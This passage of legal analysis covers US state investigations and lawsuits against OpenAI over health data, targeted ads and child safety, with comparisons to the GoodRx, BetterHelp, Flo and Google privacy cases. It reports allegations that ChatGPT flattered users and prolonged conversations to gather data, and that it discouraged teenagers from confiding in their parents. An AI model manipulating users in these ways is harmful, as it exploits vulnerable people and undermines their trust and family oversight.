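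The law firm WilmerHale (2023) saw the GoodRx and BetterHelp complaints as signs of how aggressively the FTC was willing to interpret its powers, because the agency had added unfairness claims to the usual deception claims. The criticism has some merit, because Congress has not passed a general law requiring companies to get consent before using health data, and the FTC was in effect deriving that requirement from a broad ban on unfair practices. No court ruled on the theory in either case. But it had support from both parties, since Christine Wilson, then the FTC's only Republican commissioner, backed the allegations against BetterHelp.

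Wilson also explained that the FTC was right not to use the Health Breach Notification Rule, because BetterHelp's information came only from the customer, not from several sources. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation resembles BetterHelp's questionnaire in this respect, while Health in ChatGPT is closer to GoodRx.

A list of BetterHelp's customers was itself health information, because it identified people who had sought therapy. OpenAI also sends identifiers to social networks to promote its products, but ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so using it reveals nothing about a person's health. A list of people who had visited OpenAI's page about Health in ChatGPT would reveal slightly more.

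### Flo Health and Meta

Flo is a phone app for tracking periods and pregnancy. The company assured users that it would protect their reproductive health data, according to the National Law Review. But the app contained software from Facebook, Google and the analytics company Flurry that reported what users did in the app. For example, if a woman entered the week of her pregnancy, Facebook could receive a record whose label revealed that she was pregnant.

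The FTC settled with Flo in 2021. Flo paid nothing but had to tell users about the disclosures and get their consent before sharing health information again. The app's users obtained more through a California class action against Flo and the companies that had received the data. Flurry settled in March 2025, Google a few weeks before trial, and Flo on July 31, the day before the verdict. Meta, which owns Facebook, was the only defendant left when the jury decided the case.

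The jury found that Meta had violated section 632 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act, which prohibits secretly recording confidential communications. Meta later asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to overturn what the court called "just about everything related to the verdict". In September 2025 Judge James Donato ruled that the jury had enough evidence for its verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Overturn Menstrual-Data Wiretapping Verdict* (2025).

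Meta could owe a very large sum. The users' lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). That would come to $500 million for every 100,000 members. Flo had more than 3 million users between November 2016 and February 2019, according to court papers cited in Straight Arrow News' *Federal jury finds Meta illegally farmed data from Flo period-tracker app*. However, the class with claims against Meta includes only Californians.

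The other three companies agreed to pay $59.5 million in total: $48 million from Google, $8 million from Flo and $3.5 million from Flurry. At the end of October 2026, Donato said he would give final approval to these settlements, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. Labaton's *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by one of the users' law firms, gave a total for the settlements in June 2026 but no amount for Meta, so the court had apparently not yet set the damages.

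The verdict would be of little use in a claim over ordinary ChatGPT conversations, because a company does not eavesdrop on a conversation it is part of. Meta recorded what women entered in the Flo app, whereas ChatGPT users send their messages to OpenAI itself.

The verdict is more relevant to purchase records. If a pharmacy's website reported a Californian's order for an HIV test through OpenAI's pixel, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Meta, because it would be receiving information that a customer had given to another company. The jury found against Meta even though its terms also forbade app developers from sending it health data. OpenAI could argue that a record of a completed order is not the customer's communication, or that the pharmacy had obtained consent. Private plaintiffs normally bring such claims, so the claims would add to OpenAI's legal risk more than to the states'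 inquiry.

### The Google location settlement

The states' 2022 settlement with Google concerned location data, not health data. It is still a close comparison for the OpenAI inquiry because a coalition of attorneys general investigated Google, and the dispute centered on Google's own collection and use of data.

Google told users on a help page, "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." But another account setting, Web & App Activity, was on by default and also stored location data when people used services such as Search and Maps. Google could use this data to target ads. The Associated Press revealed this in August 2018, and states led by Oregon and Nebraska investigated Google under their laws against unfair and deceptive practices (UDAP statutes).

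On November 14, 2022, Google agreed to pay 40 states $391.5 million to settle an investigation into its location tracking. The states included New York and Colorado but not California. Google also had to show users more information when they switched a location setting on or off, make the key facts about tracking hard to miss, and publish a detailed page on the location data it collects. The settlement limited how it could use and store some of that data. Google responded that the investigation concerned outdated policies it had changed years earlier. OpenAI might say the same of its February announcement by the time the current inquiry ends.

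The Google case took four years and three months from the Associated Press article to the settlement. GoodRx and BetterHelp each took about three years from the first news reports to the FTC's announcement. An inquiry that began with a subpoena in June 2026 could therefore last until 2029 or 2030. By then OpenAI may have replaced much of the ad system under investigation, so the states will need the company's older records as well as its current ones.

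Joining a coalition spreads the cost of an investigation but can bring each state less money. The $391.5 million Google settlement, about half a day's revenue for Google's parent company, averaged about $9.8 million a state. Arizona, which had sued Google on its own in 2020, settled for $85 million in October 2022, and California obtained $93 million separately in 2023.

A state that goes to trial may win far more. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech and other subjects (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). In October a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). That is more than 60 times what 40 states together got from Google, although many of the false statements were not about privacy.

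ChatGPT's settings could mislead people in a similar way to Google's. A user who turns off "Personalize ads" might believe that OpenAI has stopped using her chats for advertising, although it still uses the current chat. OpenAI's help page explains what happens when personalization is off, and no one has found a statement about these settings as plainly wrong as Google's, so a state would need evidence, such as a survey, that the settings screen itself misleads people.

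### Whether the legal theories cover use inside one company

Deception law clearly applies even when data never leaves a company. The Google settlement mainly concerned false impressions about what data Google collected and used, and the FTC charged BetterHelp separately with breaking a promise about how it would use data.

OpenAI's best defense is that it never made a general promise not to use health information for ads. GoodRx and BetterHelp assured people that their health information would stay private and then used it for advertising, whereas OpenAI disclosed in February that it would use conversations and past chats to help choose ads. A state would have to rely on narrower assurances. The clearest are Asad Awan's statement that OpenAI never matches ads using sensitive conversations and the July promise not to target ads using connected medical records or the chats that refer to them.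 If OpenAI's logs showed that it broke either assurance, it would matter little that advertisers received only totals.

California's rule on purposes is harder to apply. The state's best argument is that the rule covers a company's use of data as well as its disclosures. In January 2026 the California Attorney General wrote to retailers, grocers and hotels asking whether they used customers' shopping history, location and other data to set individual prices. The state warned that such pricing might violate the same rule it had enforced against Healthline, even though a store can set its own prices without sending the data to anyone. The state could argue that people who ask a chatbot about a lump do not expect their words to be used to sell them something, just as customers do not expect a grocer to use their past purchases to raise the price of milk.

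OpenAI can reply that the letters began an inquiry and established no violation. Healthline's readers could not see the trackers or know which companies received the titles, while ChatGPT labels its ads and OpenAI has explained how it chooses them. The Healthline judgment bans selling or sharing data in a way that reveals that someone is reading about a diagnosed condition. That ban still allows Healthline to place an ad for an MS drug beside an article about MS, provided that no outside company learns who is reading. A separate term restricts Healthline's own use of sensitive personal information that it collected before telling readers of their right to limit such use, but the judgment does not specify whether article titles count as sensitive.

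California's regulations take account of the relationship between the company and the consumer, the type of information, and how clearly the company disclosed its purposes. On those factors, OpenAI has a good defense for an ad that matches the question a user has just asked. Its defense is weaker for an ad based on a diagnosis that ChatGPT saved to memory months earlier, because the user shared the diagnosis to get better answers and may not remember that it is still stored.

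Unfairness is the theory most likely to fail when the data stays inside one company. The GoodRx complaint alleged stigma, embarrassment, emotional distress and possible harm to people's chances of getting jobs, housing or insurance. Most of these injuries can happen only if someone else learns of the illness. OpenAI can argue that no employer or insurer learns anything when its software chooses an ad. It can also point out that the FTC restricted GoodRx's disclosures but still let GoodRx show people content on its own website.

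A state could respond that a settlement addresses one company's conduct and does not establish that everything else is lawful. It could also argue that an ad can itself reveal an illness. If a woman has discussed infertility with ChatGPT and later hands her laptop to a colleague, an ad for a fertility clinic beneath a question about spreadsheets might reveal her infertility to the colleague. That injury is real but probably rare, and a state would need examples of it. Washington could avoid this difficulty by using its health-data act, which requires consent for additional uses of health data even if no one outside the company receives it.

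An unfairness claim would be stronger where one company passes health information to another, through a campaign tag or a record of a medical purchase. The second company then learns about a person's health without that person's knowledge, as Facebook did from GoodRx.

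## The states' lawsuits against OpenAI, the available penalties and the limits on state power

At least nine states sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued on June 1, eleven days before New York served its subpoena, and eight more states sued on October 14. Most of their allegations concern dangerous answers and children's safety, not ads or privacy. But the states rely on the same kind of consumer-protection law as the New York inquiry, and several of them allege that collecting users' data was part of the harm.

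### What Florida alleges

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. Four rely on Florida's UDAP statute. The others include negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

Florida alleges that OpenAI collects private information about Floridians' health, finances, relationships and children, often because ChatGPT asks for it. Florida also points out that ChatGPT's memory and the use of chats for training were on by default. According to the state, ChatGPT flatters people and suggests new subjects to keep them talking, which gives OpenAI more training data, sells subscriptions and raises the company's market value.

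Florida's complaint describes OpenAI's profit motive without mentioning the ads that ChatGPT had been showing for almost four months. Its references to advertising are about OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* connects the state's claims with OpenAI's growing ad income.

Florida also does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise about privacy. The statements it calls deceptive concern safety, reliability, testing and ChatGPT's humanlike manner. The complaint mentions adults' health information only in its factual background. In the only count about data, Florida alleges that OpenAI collected the information of children under 13, including health information, without the parental notice and consent that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires.

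Florida's complaint describes ChatGPT as a service that people get in exchange for money or "valuable consumer data", and that description could still help a state that sued over ads. If a court agreed that free users give their data in exchange for the service, OpenAI could not easily argue that those users lost nothing because ChatGPT was free.

Florida's health claims concern bad advice. The state alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for managing healthcare while knowing it was unreliable. It cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. ChatGPT had allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, an herbal supplement, with Xanax. The state also cites a study by Bean and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots identified illnesses no better than people who did not. Florida describes this as misdiagnosis by the AI, which is not quite right, because the same models named the right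 condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full details. Much of the problem was in how people and chatbots exchanged information. The models were also older than those OpenAI offered in 2026.

### The October suits

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some states make more specific claims about data.

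Arkansas makes the claim closest to the subject of the New York inquiry. It alleges that OpenAI broke a state privacy law for children and teenagers, in part by collecting minors' personal information for targeted advertising, according to Zweifel-Keegan's column *A view from DC* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI can reply that it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. That would not fully answer the claim if its age-estimating model mistook some teenagers for adults, or if the company collected data for ads before it had estimated a user's age.

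Montana uses its general privacy act to allege that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise location data without consent. OpenAI says it uses only general location to choose ads, so the location claim may depend on whether OpenAI holds more precise data. Nebraska sued under two consumer-protection statutes and a law on the design of online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Arizona alleges that offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical advice is unfair. It also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

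Phillips (2026) writes in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the states accuse OpenAI of a "reckless pursuit of profit". Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said she would not accept that a technology company could "make money by hurting Iowa's kids" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

No public evidence connects these suits with the New York subpoena. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a repost of an article from the newsletter Platformer, mentions the 42-state investigation alongside the suits but does not suggest that one led to the other. Zweifel-Keegan found that the complaints rely on already known evidence, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts. States that had obtained OpenAI's internal documents would probably have quoted them or blacked out passages based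 on them. The suits therefore appear to be separate from the investigation, although some of the eight states may also belong to the coalition.

The two efforts also have different political leadership. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while those of New York and Colorado, which reportedly help lead the inquiry, are Democrats. On the day of the October suits, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI a demand of more than 50 pages. The agency asked mainly about security and safeguards, but also requested marketing materials and documents on privacy policies, so it may now be reading some of the records that New York requested.

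### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI has answered the suits mostly by describing its protections for teenagers, while conceding that "no system can be perfect". It says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. The usage figure partly answers the charge that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive, but the average could be low even if a small number of teenagers use it very heavily.

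OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is a reasonable argument about new rules for chatbots but a weak defense to a deception claim, which concerns what one company told its own customers. None of the statements quoted in reports of the October suits addresses adults' health data or the ads they see.

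### Why the number of violations matters

UDAP statutes usually set a maximum penalty for each violation. Florida's is $10,000 for a willful violation, which in Florida means the company knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. New York's is $5,000 for deceptive acts, and Colorado's is generally $20,000. These amounts are trivial for OpenAI unless a court counts many violations, and the statutes often don't make clear what counts as a single violation.

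As an illustration, not an estimate, suppose OpenAI had falsely told users that it never used a certain kind of health conversation to choose ads. Suppose the statement stayed online for 120 days, 200,000 Floridians read it, and each then saw five ads chosen using such conversations. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so these numbers are not unreasonably high.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty in Florida |
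|---|---|---|
| The false statement | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each day it was online | 120 | $1.2 million |
| Each Floridian who read it | 200,000 | $2 billion |
| Each ad chosen using such a conversation | 1,000,000 | $10 billion |

The conduct is the same in every row, but the largest penalty is a million times the smallest. The Innovation Attorney argues that penalties counted this way could exceed any consumer class-action settlement. That is possible in theory, but judges rarely impose the maximum penalty when the number of violations is very high. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. It threw out about $42 million more for sales conversations because the state had not proved what the salespeople said. A state suing OpenAI would also need records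 of who saw which statement, and the obvious place to find them is OpenAI's logs.

The Platformer article reports that a jury in a New Mexico case about children's safety imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for misleading the public. New Mexico caps penalties at $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have found at least 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief, which brought the total to $942 million.

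The Constitution also limits penalties. In August 2025 a New York appeals court threw out an award of nearly $500 million against Donald Trump as an excessive fine, but left the finding of liability in place. Letitia James had brought that fraud case under section 63(12), and both sides appealed the ruling. She would have to consider it if she sought a very large sum from OpenAI under the same statute, especially if few users had lost money.

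### Refunds, court orders and deletion

States can also ask for restitution, which returns money to consumers, but that would do little for people on the free plan. Go subscribers do pay, but a court might hesitate to refund the whole fee to someone who used ChatGPT every day and objected only to how it chose ads. Disgorgement, in which the company gives up what it earned from the unlawful conduct, would fit better. The state would need to know how much ad revenue came from the conversations in question, which OpenAI's auction records should show.

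A court order to change the product may matter more than money. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the October suits seek penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, and some also seek limits on AI models that improve themselves. According to a Reuters report that Zweifel-Keegan links to, Florida asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models. An order over health data and ads could be much narrower. It might require OpenAI to get consent before using health conversations for ads, tell users about past changes to its rules, and hire an outside auditor to test its classifier.

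Zweifel-Keegan reports that the October suits also seek deletion of data. Florida's June complaint asked the court to stop OpenAI from collecting and processing data from children under 13 until the company gave notice and obtained parental consent, but it did not seek deletion.

Deleting data may not undo its use if a company has already trained software on it. The FTC has therefore required companies to delete the software too. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022 WeightWatchers agreed to delete data it had collected from children through its Kurbo app without proper parental consent, along with any algorithms derived from that data. Both cases ended in settlements, so they do not establish that a state court would order the same over a company's objection.

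A court could most easily order OpenAI to delete ChatGPT users' ad profiles, the lists of topics it keeps for each person. OpenAI already lets users delete their ads data, so it has the means to comply. The models that rank ads are harder to deal with, but OpenAI could retrain them without the disputed conversations. A judge would be very unlikely to order the destruction of the main ChatGPT models over ads, because they cost enormous sums to train, hundreds of millions of people use them for other things, and one person's chats may have had almost no effect on them. An order to leave certain health conversations out of the next training run would be more realistic.

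### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied, which is why people usually cannot sue Facebook over another user's lie. The Innovation Attorney points out that it is still an open question whether Section 230 protects a company whose own software writes the content. The statute's wording favors the states, because a chatbot's answer is hard to describe as information provided by someone else.

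The question matters a great deal for claims about dangerous medical advice. It matters much less for the claims New York might bring, because any false statement about how OpenAI used health conversations would be OpenAI's own. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California allowed users to pursue contract claims over scam ads on Facebook because they rested on Meta's own promises about dealing with such ads.

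OpenAI would have a better argument for immunity if a state sued over the ads themselves. A hospital's ad is the hospital's content, and in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) the federal appeals court that covers New York held that a service can keep its immunity when its algorithms choose which content to show each user. OpenAI could argue that matching an ad to a conversation is the same kind of choice. A state could reply that it was suing over the use of private messages without consent, not the publication of an ad. OpenAI's argument would also be weaker for any headline its own software had rewritten.

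### The First Amendment

The Platformer article predicts that OpenAI will argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects the words its product generates. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, but left the question open. The defense has little force against a claim about OpenAI's promises to users, because the Supreme Court has held since *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

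A health-data law such as Washington's is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling records of which drugs individual doctors prescribed, or using them for marketing. OpenAI could argue that a consent rule for health-based ads similarly burdens speech because of its commercial purpose. Washington would answer that Vermont singled out marketing and let many others use the same records, whereas its own act requires consent for any use beyond the service a person requested. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions, such as HIPAA, would be easier to defend. Washington's act also protects what patients reveal about themselves, which is more private than a doctor's prescribing habits.

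### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

Congress can override state law, and some of its members have tried to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters revived the idea that autumn, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would have to persuade judges that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the state law.

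No federal statute that displaces state consumer-protection laws for AI companies is known to have passed by early December 2026. Even the moratorium proposed in 2025 might not have stopped the New York inquiry, because it was aimed at laws written for AI and made an exception for general laws that treat AI like other products. UDAP statutes apply to chatbots as they do to other products and services, and Washington's health-data act does not single out AI either.

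A national privacy law could be a greater threat to the states' claims. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bill that failed in 2024, would have replaced most state privacy acts but preserved general consumer-protection laws. Under a similar law, Montana could lose its privacy claim while New York kept its deception claim.

COPPA already bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with its rules. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court held that state claims may go ahead if they match COPPA's requirements. Florida's claim closely copies those requirements, so it seems to fit that ruling. Florida also stresses that it brings no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case out of Florida state court. Arkansas may face a stronger challenge because its law also protects teenagers, whom COPPA does not cover.

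### Proving that people were misled

The states do not have to find anyone who believed a false statement, but they do have to establish what the statement meant. "Safe" and "trustworthy" are broad words, and OpenAI can argue that everyone understands them as general praise or that its published warnings qualify them. It can also argue, as the Platformer article predicts, that people who came to harm were in crisis before they opened ChatGPT.

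A claim about ads would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's February promise about health topics is much more precise than "safe", and the state could check it against logs. The state would not have to prove that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness or death. But jurors may care less about a vitamin ad than about a teenager's death. The October states' cases involve more serious injuries but harder disputes over causation. New York could have a simpler case but get a smaller penalty.

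### Is state action overdue or overbroad?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) supports enforcement under existing law, writing in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "No law has an AI exemption" and that rules on consumer protection, privacy and data security already apply. This is a strong argument against states waiting for a new AI statute. If OpenAI broke a promise about health conversations in April 2026, a law against deceptive practices already applied.

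OpenAI has offered the clearest public resistance to the states' approach, with Pusateri objecting to rules for one company. Altman argued more generally to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI and for the freedom it gives people. Bird quoted this at her press conference and said the attorneys general refused to accept it. Altman's argument has some force for a tool that helps many people with their health, because demanding perfect answers could lead OpenAI to stop giving useful ones, but it does much less to justify ads based on health conversations.

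Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the attorneys general seemed to "package a variety of qualms into each lawsuit" in October. The New York subpoena is open to similar criticism because it covers subjects from sycophancy to ad sales. A broad demand is easier to justify in an investigation than in a complaint, because the states do not yet know which practices were unlawful. OpenAI must still spend time and pay legal fees to respond, and a company with fewer resources might settle just to end the investigation.

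OpenAI also says ads pay for free access, so restricting them could make the free service worse. The size of that effect depends on the restriction. Just over 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare. If ads in those conversations earned about as much as ads elsewhere, banning them would cost OpenAI roughly $50 million of its approximately $1 billion in annual ad revenue. The figure could be lower, because OpenAI already keeps ads out of many such conversations, or higher, because health companies may pay more per click. Requiring consent before OpenAI used any past chat or memory to choose ads would probably cost much more, since many users would decline or ignore the request.
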